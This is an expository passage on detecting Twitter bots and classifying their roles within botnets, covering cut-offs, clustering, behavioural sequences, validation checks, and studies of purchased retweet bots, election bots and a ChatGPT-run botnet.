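Researchers can use weekly volume, retweet ratios and lifespan to label each account with a role. They can inspect graphs of each account's activity, set cut-offs, or use a program that groups accounts with similar numbers.

Abokhodair and colleagues sorted their accounts by inspecting graphs, which can reveal patterns that nobody had thought to measure. For instance, the pause in week 20 is obvious on a graph but hardly changes an account's average. But the method is impractical for thousands of accounts.

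### The Syrian scheme as a rule

A written rule gives the same answer whoever applies it. This version of the Syrian scheme assumes that the researcher already has a list of the botnet's members:

1. An account that posts more than 1,000 times a week is a core bot, and one that posts 70 times or fewer is a peripheral bot.
2. A core bot is a generator if its retweet share is under 5% and other core bots retweet it at least 1,000 times a week.
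3. Any other core bot is short-lived if its lifespan is under 6 weeks, and long-lived if its lifespan is over 25 weeks.

The limits of 70 posts, 6 weeks and 25 weeks come from the Syrian study. The limits of 1,000 posts, 5% and 1,000 retweets are only illustrative, because the study gave no cut-offs for them. The rule also drops the study's condition that short-lived bots must appear in the first 11 weeks.

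Here it is applied to six invented accounts:

| Account | Weekly volume | Retweet share | Weekly retweets of account 3 | Lifespan (weeks) | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 48% | 600 | 3 | Core, short-lived |
| 2 | 1,500 | 50% | 600 | 28 | Core, long-lived |
| 3 | 2,400 | 1% | – | 19 | Core, generator |
| 4 | 1,100 | 45% | 400 | 14 | Core, no subtype |
| 5 | 500 | 60% | 200 | 20 | None |
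| 6 | 11 | 45% | 1 | 30 | Peripheral |

Account 3 is a generator because three core bots (accounts 1, 2 and 4) retweet it 1,600 times a week between them. Account 5 posts too much to be peripheral and too little to be core, so it has no role.

If the researcher raises the cut-off for core bots from 1,000 posts to 1,600, accounts 2 and 4 lose their roles, so three of the six accounts fit no group. Account 3's label also changes, although it behaves as before. Only the 600 retweets by account 1 now come from a core bot, so account 3 stops being a generator and becomes a core bot without a subtype. Lowering the cut-off to 400 would instead make account 5 a core bot without a subtype and leave the other labels unchanged.

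The rule also does not use data on whom an account retweets. A pop fan who posts 1,640 times a week would count as a core bot if mistakenly included in the list. Requiring a bot-directed share of at least 50% would exclude the fan, but the rule would then need an exemption for generators. Censoring can also cause errors. Account 1 should not count as short-lived if it was still posting when observation stopped.

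### Where to put a cut-off

If accounts fall into two well-separated groups, a cut-off anywhere in the gap between them produces the same grouping. Researchers can check for such a gap by moving the cut-off and counting the accounts on each side.

Shevtsov, Antonakaki and colleagues (2020), in *Discovery and classification of Twitter bots*, did this with 720 million tweets collected between 2016 and 2018, mostly from Greek-speaking users. They looked for accounts that posted nearly the same text at nearly the same time. Two tweets counted as copies if they appeared within about ten minutes of each other and the words they shared made up at least 70% of all the different words in the pair. The researchers then removed accounts with fewer than 100 tweets in the year and those whose tweets were rarely copies. The number of accounts left in the 2016 data depended heavily on what counted as rarely:

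| Minimum share of copied tweets | Accounts left |
|---|---|
| 0% | 38,541 |
| 1% | 21,482 |
| 3% | 11,800 |
| 5% | 8,496 |
| 10% | 5,549 |

Shevtsov and colleagues chose a limit of 5%. A limit of 10% would have removed another 35% of the accounts, and the count doesn't level off anywhere in the table. The data therefore have no natural dividing line, and the 5% limit is a judgement about how much copying could be coincidence.

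They chose the ten-minute window partly to save computing time. On a month of test data, it took 9 hours to find about 1.6 million pairs of similar tweets, while a 20-minute window took 34 hours to find 2.2 million. In *Setting the clock*, Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026) tested how much such choices matter, using 14 campaigns with known members. They linked accounts that reposted the same post within windows of between ten seconds and a day. With short windows they found tightly synchronised groups, and with long ones they also found slower groups but were more likely to link people who had independently shared a popular post. Overlapping consecutive windows made almost no difference.

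A fixed cut-off may also be too strict for quiet accounts and too lenient for busy ones. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) showed this in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* for cosine similarity, a common measure of how alike two accounts are. In their study, it is 0 if two accounts have no hashtags in common and 1 if they use the same hashtags in the same proportions. In data on a Cuban operation, the median similarity expected by chance rose from about 0.2 for accounts with ten hashtag uses to above 0.9 for accounts with 500. A cut-off of 0.7 would have flagged two pairs of accounts that both had a similarity of about 0.74, although chance would produce a value that high less than 1% of the time for the quieter pair and more than 90% of the time for the busier one.

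Silva and colleagues instead compared each pair of accounts with 100,000 random draws for equally active accounts, and ranked accounts by the result. They tested the ranking on nine operations that platforms had identified. On average, their best version ranked a random member of the operation above a random outsider about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The rate was close to 100% for a Venezuelan operation but only 34% for one of the Iranian ones. Correcting for activity removes one source of error, but it can't reveal an operation whose members don't share unusual material.

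### Clustering

Clustering programs group accounts with similar measurements, so the researcher does not have to set a cut-off for each measurement. A common method, k-means, starts with a chosen number of centres. It assigns each account to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its accounts, and repeats these steps until the groups stop changing.

Researchers usually put weekly volume on a logarithmic scale before grouping accounts, so that equal ratios become equal distances. On a linear scale, accounts 3 and 4 (2,400 and 1,100 posts) would be farther apart than accounts 5 and 6 (500 and 11), even though account 3 posts only about twice as much as account 4 and account 5 posts 45 times as much as account 6.

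The researcher must then rescale the measurements so that their units do not affect the result. Retweet share runs from 0 to 1, so without rescaling, a two-week difference in lifespan would outweigh any difference in retweet share. Researchers usually subtract each measurement's mean and divide by its standard deviation. This gives every measurement equal weight, so including several that overlap exaggerates what they share. Including all three retweet ratios, for example, would give retweeting too much weight, because one is the product of the other two.

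A generator that never retweets has an undefined bot-directed share, and entering it as 0 would make the generator look more like a peripheral bot.

The distance between two accounts is usually the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between their measurements. With a single measurement, it is the difference between the two values.

The researcher must also choose the number of groups, often with the help of the silhouette score, which shows how well an account fits its group:

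s = (b − a) ÷ max(a, b)

Here a is the account's average distance to the other members of its own group, and b is its average distance to those of the nearest other group. These letters are unrelated to the b and s used earlier for retweet counts. A score near 1 means the account is much closer to its own group than to any other, and a negative score means it is closer to another group.

Suppose a program groups the six accounts by the logarithm (base 10) of their weekly volume, and puts accounts 1 to 5 together and account 6 on its own. Account 5 is an average of 0.51 from accounts 1 to 4 and 1.66 from account 6:

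s = (1.66 − 0.51) ÷ 1.66 ≈ 0.69

So account 5, which had no role under the written rule, fits well with the core bots. On the raw post counts, however, it is an average of 1,200 from accounts 1 to 4 and only 489 from account 6:

s = (489 − 1,200) ÷ 1,200 ≈ −0.59

Account 5 now looks as if it belongs with the peripheral bot, so even with clustering, its group depends on the researcher's judgement about which scale to use.

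To choose the number of groups, researchers often try several and keep the one with the highest average silhouette. This method disfavours rare roles because, by convention, an account alone in its group scores 0. A botnet's only generator therefore adds nothing to the average when it has its own group, however unusual it is.

Varol and colleagues produced their ten clusters by applying k-means to the 100 account features most useful to their bot detector. They chose the number of clusters partly by silhouette scores, and read random accounts from each cluster to see what it contained. Three clusters were mostly bots. One held self-promoting accounts, such as recruiters and porn actresses, and another held very active spam accounts with few followers. Accounts in the third mostly shared news links or activity from other services, such as YouTube and Instagram, through connected apps. A fourth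 cluster mixed sophisticated bots, humans and accounts that combined the two, and the remaining six were mostly human.

These clusters describe kinds of account across Twitter, not roles within a botnet. The researchers chose the features to separate bots from humans, and a feature that does this well may be useless for telling one kind of bot from another. The program does not name its clusters, so someone has to interpret them, whether there are ten or the 18 that Sun and colleagues found among Reddit bots.

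### Keeping the order of actions

Totals leave out the order of an account's activity. An account that alternates between original posts and retweets has a retweet share of 50%, and so does one that writes only original posts for ten weeks and then only retweets, at the same rate, for another ten. The second account may have changed roles halfway through, but its totals cannot show this.

*DNA-inspired online behavioral modeling and its application to spambot detection* (2016) describes digital DNA, a method that keeps the order of an account's posts by turning them into a string of letters, with A for an original tweet, C for a reply and T for a retweet. An account that wrote two tweets, retweeted three and then replied to someone becomes AATTTC. The strings had up to 3,200 letters because that was the most tweets that could be retrieved from one timeline.

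Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017), in *Social Fingerprinting*, looked for accounts whose strings share long stretches. AATTTC and CTTTCA, for example, share TTTC. For each number k, a program finds the longest stretch shared by at least k accounts. As k grows, this length falls quickly among unrelated people, but among bots running the same software it stays long until k includes nearly all of them. In a mixed group, the length drops sharply once k exceeds roughly the number of bots, and the method labels the accounts that share the last long stretch before the drop as bots.

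Cresci and colleagues tested this on two botnets. One had 991 accounts that retweeted a candidate in Rome's 2014 mayoral election within minutes of each of his posts. The rest of the time, they posted a few tweets a day, mainly quotations from well-known people, and looked much like ordinary users. The other had 464 accounts that advertised products on Amazon. The researchers mixed each botnet with a similar number of people who had answered a question sent to them on Twitter.

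Without any labelled examples, the method found 963 of the 991 political bots and wrongly flagged 18 people. It found 398 of the 464 advertising bots and wrongly flagged no one. The Matthews correlation coefficients for these results are 0.952 and 0.867, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. An older classifier that judged accounts one at a time found only 169 of the political bots.

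Digital DNA still depends partly on totals. Two people who only retweet will both have long runs of T and look alike, even if they have never shared the same post. Digital DNA also can't distinguish a generator from a newsroom, since both produce long runs of A. *Exposing influence campaigns in the age of LLMs* describes a sequence that also records what happens to an account, such as being retweeted or replied to. This could help identify generators. Other researchers have turned digital DNA into images for neural networks to classify, according to *Social Media Bot Detection Research*.

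In *A language framework for modeling social media account behavior*, Nwala, Flammini and Menczer (2023) added pauses. Their system, Behavioral Languages for Online Characterization (BLOC), writes T for an original post and r for a retweet of an account that the user doesn't follow, and can mark a pause of more than a minute with a dot. The string rrrr.T means four retweets in quick succession, a pause and then an original post. A second string records what each post contains, such as text, links or hashtags. To compare accounts, a program counts short combinations of symbols and gives more weight to those that few accounts use.

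Nwala and colleagues compared several methods on 32,056 bots and as many humans from existing collections. The F1 score combines the share of flagged accounts that are bots with the share of bots that the method flags, and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | F1 | Number of features |
|---|---|---|
| Botometer's features | 0.921 | 1,160 |
| BLOC | 0.892 | 197 |
| Digital DNA (types of action) | 0.636 | – |

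Calling every account a bot would have scored about 0.67, slightly more than digital DNA did. The method probably did badly because the collections combined many unrelated kinds of bot, whereas Cresci and colleagues had tested one botnet at a time. When Nwala and colleagues put digital DNA strings through BLOC's classifier, the score rose to 0.865, so most of BLOC's advantage came from how its classifier compared accounts, and little came from the pauses.

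BLOC can also group accounts without labels. Nwala and colleagues took the 1,000 most active accounts in each month of a collection of tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, from January to September 2021, and linked those with a similarity of at least 0.98. This produced 163 clusters, of which they described 24. Some looked like roles in a botnet. In one, three accounts wrote nothing and had each retweeted the same account exactly 1,004 times. In another, two accounts had retweeted each other 313 times. Other clusters held vaccine-appointment bots and news outlets. But BLOC does not take the meaning of posts into account, and one cluster contained both a local television station and a website known for misinformation.

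The most recent of these methods measures how much an account's behaviour changes. In *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026), Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues cut each BLOC string into segments, for example every four actions or at every pause of more than an hour. They then measured the distance between each segment and either the one before it or everything before it. Human accounts usually changed moderately. Some bots hardly changed, while others changed abruptly, perhaps because their operators had given them a new purpose.

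Their best version scored 0.86 on the same collections of bots and humans, compared with 0.92 for Botometer. It did better at separating members of information operations from other accounts that discussed the same topics. Its mean score over 32 campaigns was 0.88, ranging from 0.71 to 1.00, while the best of three existing methods averaged 0.76. These scores somewhat overstate its performance because the researchers tried several settings and reported the best.

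Ariyarathne and colleagues measured distance in two ways, which allows a rough test of whether order matters. One method counts the symbols in each segment and ignores their order. The other compresses the two segments together, as a zip program would, and checks how much space this saves, which depends partly on order. The compression method was better at finding bots when four-action segments were compared with everything before them (0.86 against 0.80), but the two methods tied at 0.81 when segments were compared only with the one before. On a botnet that used ChatGPT to write its posts, the counting method scored slightly higher (0.94 against 0.93). Order seems to help in some cases, but less than one might expect.

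All these tests concern whether an account is a bot or belongs to an operation. None checks whether sequences can identify the roles within a botnet, although they should be able to detect the change from writing to retweeting in the earlier example.

### Checking the groups

Any of these methods will produce groups, even from accounts that have no real roles. Researchers can check the groups in several ways.

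One is to have two people sort the same accounts independently and compare the results using Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two students who labelled accounts for Cresci and colleagues had a kappa of 0.824 for the political accounts but only 0.351 for the advertising ones. Much of this difference may come from the proportion of bots in each group, which was about 50% for the political accounts and 89% for the advertising ones. If both students used the labels in those proportions, they would have agreed by chance on 50% of the political accounts and 81% of the advertising ones, and their observed agreement would have been about 91% and 88%. Kappa will often be low for the same reason when nearly every account in a botnet has the same role, so researchers should report the raw agreement too.

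Varol and colleagues' four volunteers agreed on 75% of accounts, with a kappa of 0.41. In both studies, people judged whether accounts were bots, so their agreement is weak evidence of how well they would agree on roles.

Resampling checks whether a grouping depends on a few accounts. The researcher draws many random samples from the list, repeats the clustering on each, and counts how often the same accounts end up together. This is a hard test for rare roles. If a botnet has 130 accounts and each sample consists of 130 draws with replacement, a given account will be missing from about 37% of the samples:

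(1 − 1/130)¹³⁰ ≈ 0.37

A botnet's only generator would be missing from the resamples just as often, and its group would disappear with it. Resampling therefore can't establish that generators are a stable category.

A stricter check is to set the rule or train the program on some botnets and test it on others. The tests of BLOC and behaviour change instead held back individual accounts, so the program could learn from other members of the same botnet or campaign. Ariyarathne and colleagues found that accounts changed in similar ways within a campaign but differently across campaigns, so it is much easier to classify accounts from a campaign the program was trained on than accounts from a new one.

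None of these checks shows that the roles are real. That requires ground truth, meaning knowledge of what an account really is that does not come from the features being tested. Researchers usually substitute a platform's list of accounts that it removed for taking part in an operation. The list identifies the accounts involved but not their roles, and the platform may have chosen them partly by their behaviour. Nwala and colleagues found that all the methods they tested did much better on the last weeks of campaigns than on the first, which suggests that Twitter caught the accounts once their behaviour had become conspicuous.

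An operator's own records would be better evidence. A script's task list, or a marketing firm's instructions like those that may have existed for the Rome campaign, could show which accounts were assigned to write posts and which to repeat them. These records would still show only the intended roles, and an account assigned to write original posts may have spent most of its time retweeting.

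## Tests on other Twitter botnets and in later years

One of the best tests of how far the Syrian roles apply to other botnets came from buying retweets. This gives a researcher evidence almost as good as an operator's records, because the accounts that deliver the retweets must be for hire.

### Retweets bought on the black market

For a study published in 2019, the computer scientist Jennifer Golbeck set up a Twitter account with no followers and posted 18 deliberately dull tweets. She then paid vendors for 100 retweets of each. Genuine users had little reason to share these tweets, so the accounts that did were almost certainly working for the vendors.

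In *Characterizing Retweet Bots*, Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer revisited these accounts about three and a half years later. Most were suspended or inactive by then, but 862 remained available. In October 2020 they collected up to 3,200 of the latest posts from each.

Elmas and colleagues also used a second, larger group of accounts. Golbeck had looked at what else the purchased bots retweeted, assumed that those posts were paid for too, and listed the other accounts that had retweeted them. Elmas and colleagues kept the 5,332 accounts that Twitter had since suspended and dropped 780 that it had not suspended. They recovered roughly 1% of the suspended accounts' posts from the Internet Archive. The paper gives the total for both groups as 6,199, but they add up to 6,194.

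The evidence for the suspended group is less direct, because a customer's post could also have attracted real readers. But 3,750 of the 5,332 accounts were registered within four days in October 2013, which is unlikely if their owners were unconnected.

For comparison, the researchers collected posts from 27,622 accounts that earlier studies had labelled human.

| Measure | Purchased bots | Human accounts |
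|---|---|---|
| Mean retweet share | 91% | 34% |
| Accounts with a retweet share of at least 80% | 86% | 9% |
| Mean posts per day | 12.2 | 9.7 |
| Mean posts on the account's busiest day | 40.2 | 60.6 |
| Accounts that ever posted at least 50 times in a day | 16% | 42% |
| Mean time between one retweet of a post and the next | 3.4 seconds | 1,469 seconds |

Retweet share separated bots from people well, but post volume did not. People were more than twice as likely as bots to have reached 50 posts in a day, the level that Howard and Kollanyi had treated as a sign of heavy automation. About 70% of the bots posted between 25 and 40 times on their busiest day. The vendor may have set a limit, or may have had no more orders to fill.

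The paper contradicts itself on how much the two groups posted in total. Its table gives a mean of 24,500 posts for bots and 6,100 for humans, while its text gives 6,153 for bots and 24,560 for humans. The text is probably right. The bots' totals clustered between 1,000 and 3,000 posts and between 7,000 and 9,000, which is hard to reconcile with a mean of 24,500. The archive also held 331,831 posts by the suspended accounts, and if that was 1% of their output, each had posted about 6,200 times:

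331,831 × 100 ÷ 5,332 ≈ 6,200

The purchase also makes it possible to check other researchers' labels. An existing collection of accounts that tweeted about company shares included 797 of the 862 live bots. The program used to label the collection had classed 133 of those 797, or 17%, as human.

Those labels were partly true, because most of the live accounts seem to have belonged to real people before someone hijacked them. Most were created between 2009 and 2013 but began retweeting heavily only in March 2017. The owners of 33 accounts wrote that they had been hacked, and some complained about retweets they had not made. Nearly all the accounts (816 of 862) were active between March and August 2017, and most stopped posting at the end of August, after about six months as bots.

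Most of the suspended accounts, by contrast, appear to have been created in bulk in 2013 and left idle until about April 2015. In both groups, the accounts were years old when they became active. A detector that treats new accounts as suspicious would have missed this suspicious gap between creation and activity, and so would a researcher who took an account's age for its lifespan.

### The Syrian rule on purchased bots

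As written, the Syrian rule classifies an account as a core bot if it posts more than 1,000 times a week and as a peripheral bot if it posts 70 times a week or fewer. The average purchased bot posted 12.2 times a day, or about 85 times a week, so it fits neither category.

The average could be misleading, since the paper does not state whether it includes days when an account was idle. But even at their busiest, the bots would not have been core bots. An account that posts 1,000 times in a week must post at least 143 times on at least one day, and about 70% of the purchased bots never posted more than 40 times in a day. The live group made 14,069 retweets on its peak day, 30 July 2017. If about 750 accounts were active, they averaged 19 retweets each, a rate of about 130 a week.

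Other botnets fare no better. The average vanished account in the Brexit study, at about one referendum tweet a week, would count as peripheral.

Lowering the threshold for core bots to 80 posts a week would include the average purchased bot, but it would also include many people, since the human accounts averaged 68 posts a week and varied more from day to day. The threshold of 1,000 worked in Syria because the operator, unlike the retweet vendors, ran its core bots at a rate few people could match.

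Elmas and colleagues did not calculate what share of the bots' retweets were of other bots, but it must have been low. Among the live accounts, 58% had never been retweeted, and another 26% had received between one and ten retweets. The bots could therefore have been retweeting one another only if a few of them received nearly all the retweets, as the Syrian generator did. This is unlikely because each bot spread its retweets across many accounts. On average, the number of different accounts a bot retweeted was about half its number of retweets, or about two retweets per account. The average bot's timeline contained some 1,400 retweets, which implies around 700 different accounts.

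Among the suspended accounts, 98.2% had no recorded retweets. This figure is weaker evidence, despite looking even more decisive, because the archive captured tweets from the live stream as people posted them, when almost no tweet has been retweeted.

The purchased bots did the same job as the repeaters in the Syrian botnet, but none of them was a generator. Customers supplied the posts and the bots repeated them. The Syrian scheme classifies only the members of a botnet, so it cannot represent this division of labour between bots and customers.

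The scheme also has no category for hijacked accounts. It treats a peripheral bot as a real person who retweeted the botnet without knowing what it was. A hijacked account also belongs to a real person, but for six months it is fully part of the botnet, so any figure calculated over its whole timeline will mix the owner's behaviour with the vendor's.

### A botnet of likes and replies

In other botnets, bots promoted posts written by other bots, but by means other than retweets. In *Don't @ Me*, Wright and Anise describe one such botnet, which they found in May 2018 while working for the security company Duo Security. Its bots copied the name and picture of a well-known cryptocurrency account, then replied to one of that account's real tweets with a link to a fake giveaway. By following connections from the first bots they found, they identified at least 15,000 bots.

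Wright and Anise divided the botnet into three tiers. The first consisted of the bots that published the scam. The second consisted of "hub" accounts that many of these bots followed. Wright and Anise could not tell what the hubs contributed; the hubs may have been ordinary accounts that the bots followed to look normal. The third consisted of amplification bots, which did nothing but like the scam tweets to make them look popular.

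The measurements used on the Syrian botnet would miss most of this. A publishing bot has a retweet share near zero, as a generator does, but the rule also requires a generator to receive retweets from core bots, and the publishing bots received likes instead. An amplification bot posts nothing, so its weekly volume is zero and its retweet ratios and lifespan cannot be calculated. A researcher who collected only tweets would not know these accounts existed. Even Wright and Anise had trouble finding them, because Twitter offered no official way to list the accounts that had liked a tweet, so they had to use an unofficial method.

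The publishing bots also changed during the few months Wright and Anise watched them. They inserted unusual characters and extra spaces into their text, edited the stolen profile pictures slightly and began to impersonate celebrities. None of these changes would have affected their role, so classifying by behaviour has an advantage when an operator is trying to evade a text filter.

Wright and Anise mention that the security company Symantec had described a similar structure in a botnet that advertised diet products, with separate accounts for publishing, amplifying and following. They contrast both with the Star Wars and Bursty botnets, in which every bot behaved alike. A new botnet may therefore not divide the work among its accounts. If it doesn't, a program that must return three groups will still do so, but the groups won't correspond to different roles.

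### Bots in elections from 2016 to 2020

Election studies cover much larger sets of accounts, usually accounts that a detector has labelled as bots. They show whether bots in general behaved like the Syrian core, but cannot show how one operator organised a botnet.

*Bots, elections, and social media* (2019) compares the same accounts during the US elections of 2016 and 2018. In 2016, bots clearly tweeted at a higher rate than humans, and the difference was most visible at intervals of ten minutes to three hours between tweets. By 2018 the difference had vanished. According to Defense One's *Twitter Bots Are Becoming More Human-Like* (2019), the comparison covered 244,699 accounts, of which Botometer classified 12.6%, or about 31,000, as bots. Most of these bots' posts in 2016 were retweets.

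Because the researchers followed the same accounts, the change cannot be due to new bots replacing old ones. But an account had to survive two years to be included, and Twitter was probably more likely to suspend the most mechanical bots. The bots in the study may have escaped suspension because their operators were willing to change the bots' behaviour.

Luceri, Cardoso and Giordano (2020), in *Down the bot hole*, studied the year before the 2018 midterm elections in more detail. Their dataset contained 98 million election tweets from 943,126 accounts, of which 184,545 were classified as bots based on Botometer scores. Retweets made up 81% of the bots' posts and 74% of the humans'.

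That 7-point gap is far smaller than the 57-point gap between the purchased bots and their human controls. One reason is that everyone retweets more when the subject is an election. Another may be that many of the accounts labelled as bots were people. If real election bots retweeted as much as the purchased ones, people would have to have written about 59% of the posts attributed to bots for the retweet share to fall to 81%. There is no way to know whether that happened, but errors in the list could easily hide a difference in behaviour.

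The bots averaged 218 election tweets each over the year, and the humans 70. Luceri and colleagues called an account hyperactive if it averaged more than one such tweet a day and was active for more than one day. These accounts, about 9% of the total, produced around 70% of the tweets. One group of 19,000 hyperactive bots, involved since a year before the election, produced 30.6 million tweets, or about 1,600 each (31 a week).

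The Syrian rule would class these hyperactive bots as peripheral. The researchers could recover only 74% of the original tweets, but correcting for the loss raises the figure to just 42 a week. The counts are low partly because they leave out posts on other subjects. Even so, an account can be among the busiest 9% in one study and in the quietest group of another, so words such as "hyperactive" and "core" mean little unless the researcher gives the numbers behind them.

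Luceri and colleagues were alarmed that a third of humans' retweets were of posts by bots. Bots had written a large share of the posts available to retweet, however. They produced 5.7 million original tweets and humans 9.6 million:

5.68 ÷ (5.68 + 9.64) ≈ 0.37

If people had chosen at random among these tweets, 37% of their retweets would have been of bots. The actual share was slightly lower, at about a third, so people showed no preference for bots' posts. This comparison is rough because some of the retweets may have been of accounts outside the study. The result still differs from the Syrian case, in which the botnet's posts reached the list of most retweeted tweets mainly through its own members. In 2018, people shared large numbers of posts written by accounts labelled as bots, and more bots that wrote original tweets joined the discussion as the election approached.

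For *Characterizing social media manipulation in the 2020 U.S. presidential election*, Ferrara, Chang and colleagues (2020) collected more than 240 million tweets posted between 20 June and 9 September. USC's summary, *Election 2020 chatter on Twitter busy with bots and conspiracy theorists*, reports that there were thousands of bots and that most of them promoted right-leaning conspiracy theories such as QAnon.

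*Social Bots and Social Media Manipulation in 2020* (2021), however, describes differences found in a manual check of tweets from bots on each side of American politics. Left-leaning bots' tweets had a much less regular structure and showed fewer signs of automation, while other bots' tweets repeated similar combinations of hashtags and often linked to conspiracy websites.

In Bruno and colleagues' figures for the 2019 British election, under 4% of bots' retweets went to other bots, whereas the Syrian median was 99%. The British figure is an average over many operators, so it could hide a small botnet like the Syrian one. But the contrast suggests that the Syrian core bots were unusual, and that a detector can classify an account as a bot even when its bot-directed share is low.

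### When bots reply instead

The mix of posts from bots can change quickly. *Echoes of Automation* (2025), a study of Brazil, classifies accounts with BotometerLite, a faster version of Botometer. It counts accounts as bots using score thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. With the 0.9 threshold, replies rose from about 25% of the bots' posts to nearly 80% after the 2018 presidential election, while the humans' reply rate stayed between 20% and 40%.

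When replies make up 80% of posts, retweets can make up at most 20%. The group's retweet share must therefore have fallen sharply or already been low, although the paper describes retweeting as one of the bots' main activities. A role based on retweet share would not have lasted through the election. Individual bots did not necessarily change their behaviour, since some accounts may have stopped posting while others started. The jump in replies was most pronounced at a threshold of 0.9, so the result also depends on which accounts the researchers classified as bots.

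Ng and Carley, by contrast, found that replying in threads was more typical of humans, because a reply requires some understanding of the conversation. Both findings can be correct, since Ng and Carley compared humans with bots in general, while the Brazilian comparison covers high-scoring accounts around a single election. A bot can also reply without understanding the conversation, as the cryptocurrency scammers did when they pasted the same offer under other people's tweets.

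### Changes within the groups

The studies so far mostly compare individual accounts, but Paudel, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) compared groups in *How the Tables Have Turned*. They compared two older families of Twitter bots, one used for advertising and one for politics, with newer bots. They found that the newer bots had an "evolved core-periphery structure", were deeply embedded in the networks of accounts they communicated with, and kept to niche topics.

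"Core" and "periphery" have their usual network-analysis meaning here, so this finding is not clear support for the Syrian roles. An account is in the core if it has many links to other well-connected accounts, regardless of how often it posts. The Syrian peripheral bots were probably people, whereas the peripheral accounts in these networks are bots. Paudel and colleagues also found that the newer bots varied in how they wrote their content, and that different accounts came to lead in different communication roles. Both findings would make the newer bots harder to divide into accounts that write and accounts that repeat.

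After 2018, much of the research moved from bots to coordination. In *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2026) trace the change to Facebook, which introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" in July 2018. Facebook's 2019 definition required several accounts or pages to work together to mislead people, with fake accounts at the centre of the operation, but it did not require automation. In 2021 Facebook added a category for networks made up mainly of authentic users who organise to cause harm.

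A list of coordinated accounts may therefore include hired workers and volunteers as well as bots, so it would be a mistake to apply a scheme for bot roles without first checking for automation. However, the researchers who studied the Syrian botnet also found it through its coordination and inferred automation afterwards, so the newer approach is close to theirs.

Tardelli and colleagues (2024) tracked coordinated groups on Twitter through time instead of drawing one network for the whole period. They found that some groups were much more stable than others, and that a single network could misrepresent the unstable ones. Measuring an account's role over the whole period can cause the same problem. If an account belongs to a group for only a few weeks, a bot-directed share calculated over six months will be too low, because most of that period's retweets went elsewhere. The list of members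 therefore needs to show when each account belonged to the group, just as the labels for hijacked accounts need dates.

### Training on some botnets and testing on another

Researchers have tested whether a method built on some botnets works on others, though only for detecting bots. In *LOBO* ("Leave One Botnet Out"), Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2018) assembled more than 1.5 million bots of about 20 kinds, including the Star Wars and Bursty botnets, fake followers and spammers. They trained a program to tell bots from humans using every kind of bot except one, then counted how many bots of the missing kind it recognised. To keep the largest botnets from dominating, they drew 500 accounts from each kind that had enough. They repeated the test 100 times.

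On average, the program recognised 57.5% of bots of a kind absent from its training data. The rate ranged from 98% for the Bursty bots to under 1% for one group of spammers. The program presumably did well on the Bursty bots because its 30 measurements included how many seconds an account had been active, and the training data contained other bots that had also posted briefly and stopped.

The paper compares the 57.5% with an accuracy of 94.3% for a program trained on every kind of bot. This comparison is doubtful because the second figure is probably the accuracy over all the test accounts, including humans. It is almost identical for every kind of bot, between 93.9% and 95.2%. Another experiment in the paper gives a better comparison, in which Echeverría and colleagues added a few examples of the missing kind to the training data and measured how quickly recognition improved.

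| Kind of bot left out | No examples | 16 examples | 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursty | 97.4% | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| Star Wars | 59.4% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Job-offer spam | 4.0% | 95.2% | 99.5% |
| Bots caught by decoy accounts | 80.0% | 80.0% | 84.3% |

Average recognition across the 13 kinds of bot in this experiment rose from about 58% with no examples to about 92% with 256. Recognition is therefore worse for unfamiliar bots, even if the paper's headline comparison slightly exaggerates the difference. Recognition of the bots caught by decoy accounts hardly improved, probably because they had little in common except how researchers had found them.

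Wright and Anise similarly found that a program was only 83% accurate on the cryptocurrency bots they studied, although it had distinguished bots from humans almost perfectly in an older collection.

Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, explained why such programs do so well on familiar data. They tried to separate the bots from the humans in 11 widely used collections by using at most four yes-or-no questions about each account. In one collection, checking only whether an account had ever tweeted the word "earthquake" gave 98% accuracy. The humans in that collection came from an earlier project on natural disasters, so the accuracy reflected how researchers had chosen the accounts rather than how bots behave.

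They then trained a more powerful program on all but one of the collections and tested it on the one left out. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on bots and on humans. Guessing gives 50%. The result was between 52% and 57% for six of the ten collections tested. It exceeded 75% for only three, which shared accounts or methods with collections in the training data.

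Some researchers had hoped to solve the problem by sorting bots into types, such as spammers and fake followers, and training a separate detector for each. Hays and colleagues took the spammers from seven collections and used a program to identify which collection each had come from. Its balanced accuracy was 75%, compared with about 14% for guessing. For fake followers from two collections, one question was enough to reach 94%. Accounts with the same label had little behaviour in common. One set of spammers had liked several tweets while others had liked none, and another set wrote in Italian.

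None of these tests involved core bots, peripheral bots or generators, so they do not prove that role rules would fail on a new botnet. But role rules rely on some of the same measurements, including the number of tweets, and classifying bots by role does not protect against the same problem. The word "earthquake" reflected how one team had found its human accounts, and the limit of 1,000 posts a week may likewise reflect something about how one operator set up his software in 2012.

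The learning experiment is more encouraging, as it suggests that sorting a few dozen accounts by hand could be enough to adapt a rule to a new botnet if the accounts in each role resemble one another. This would not work for a role with a single member, such as the only generator in a botnet, because there would not be 16 examples to learn from.

### Language models and paid replies

In the Syrian botnet, one account wrote many tweets for the others to retweet. Language models make this less necessary, because every account can now produce its own text at little cost.

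An early case was fox8, a Twitter botnet of 1,140 accounts that Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer described in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023). The accounts appeared to use ChatGPT to write their posts, and they promoted suspicious websites. They were exposed because they posted some of the model's stock refusals, which begin with phrases such as "as an AI language model". Like the Syrian core bots, the accounts replied to and retweeted one another, but they also posted machine-written text, so they were both generators and repeaters. More careful operators would have filtered out the refusals, so fox8 may not be typical.

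Ariyarathne and colleagues' test on a ChatGPT botnet showed that behaviour can reveal such accounts even when their writing does not. The test did not establish whether the accounts in such a botnet have distinct roles.

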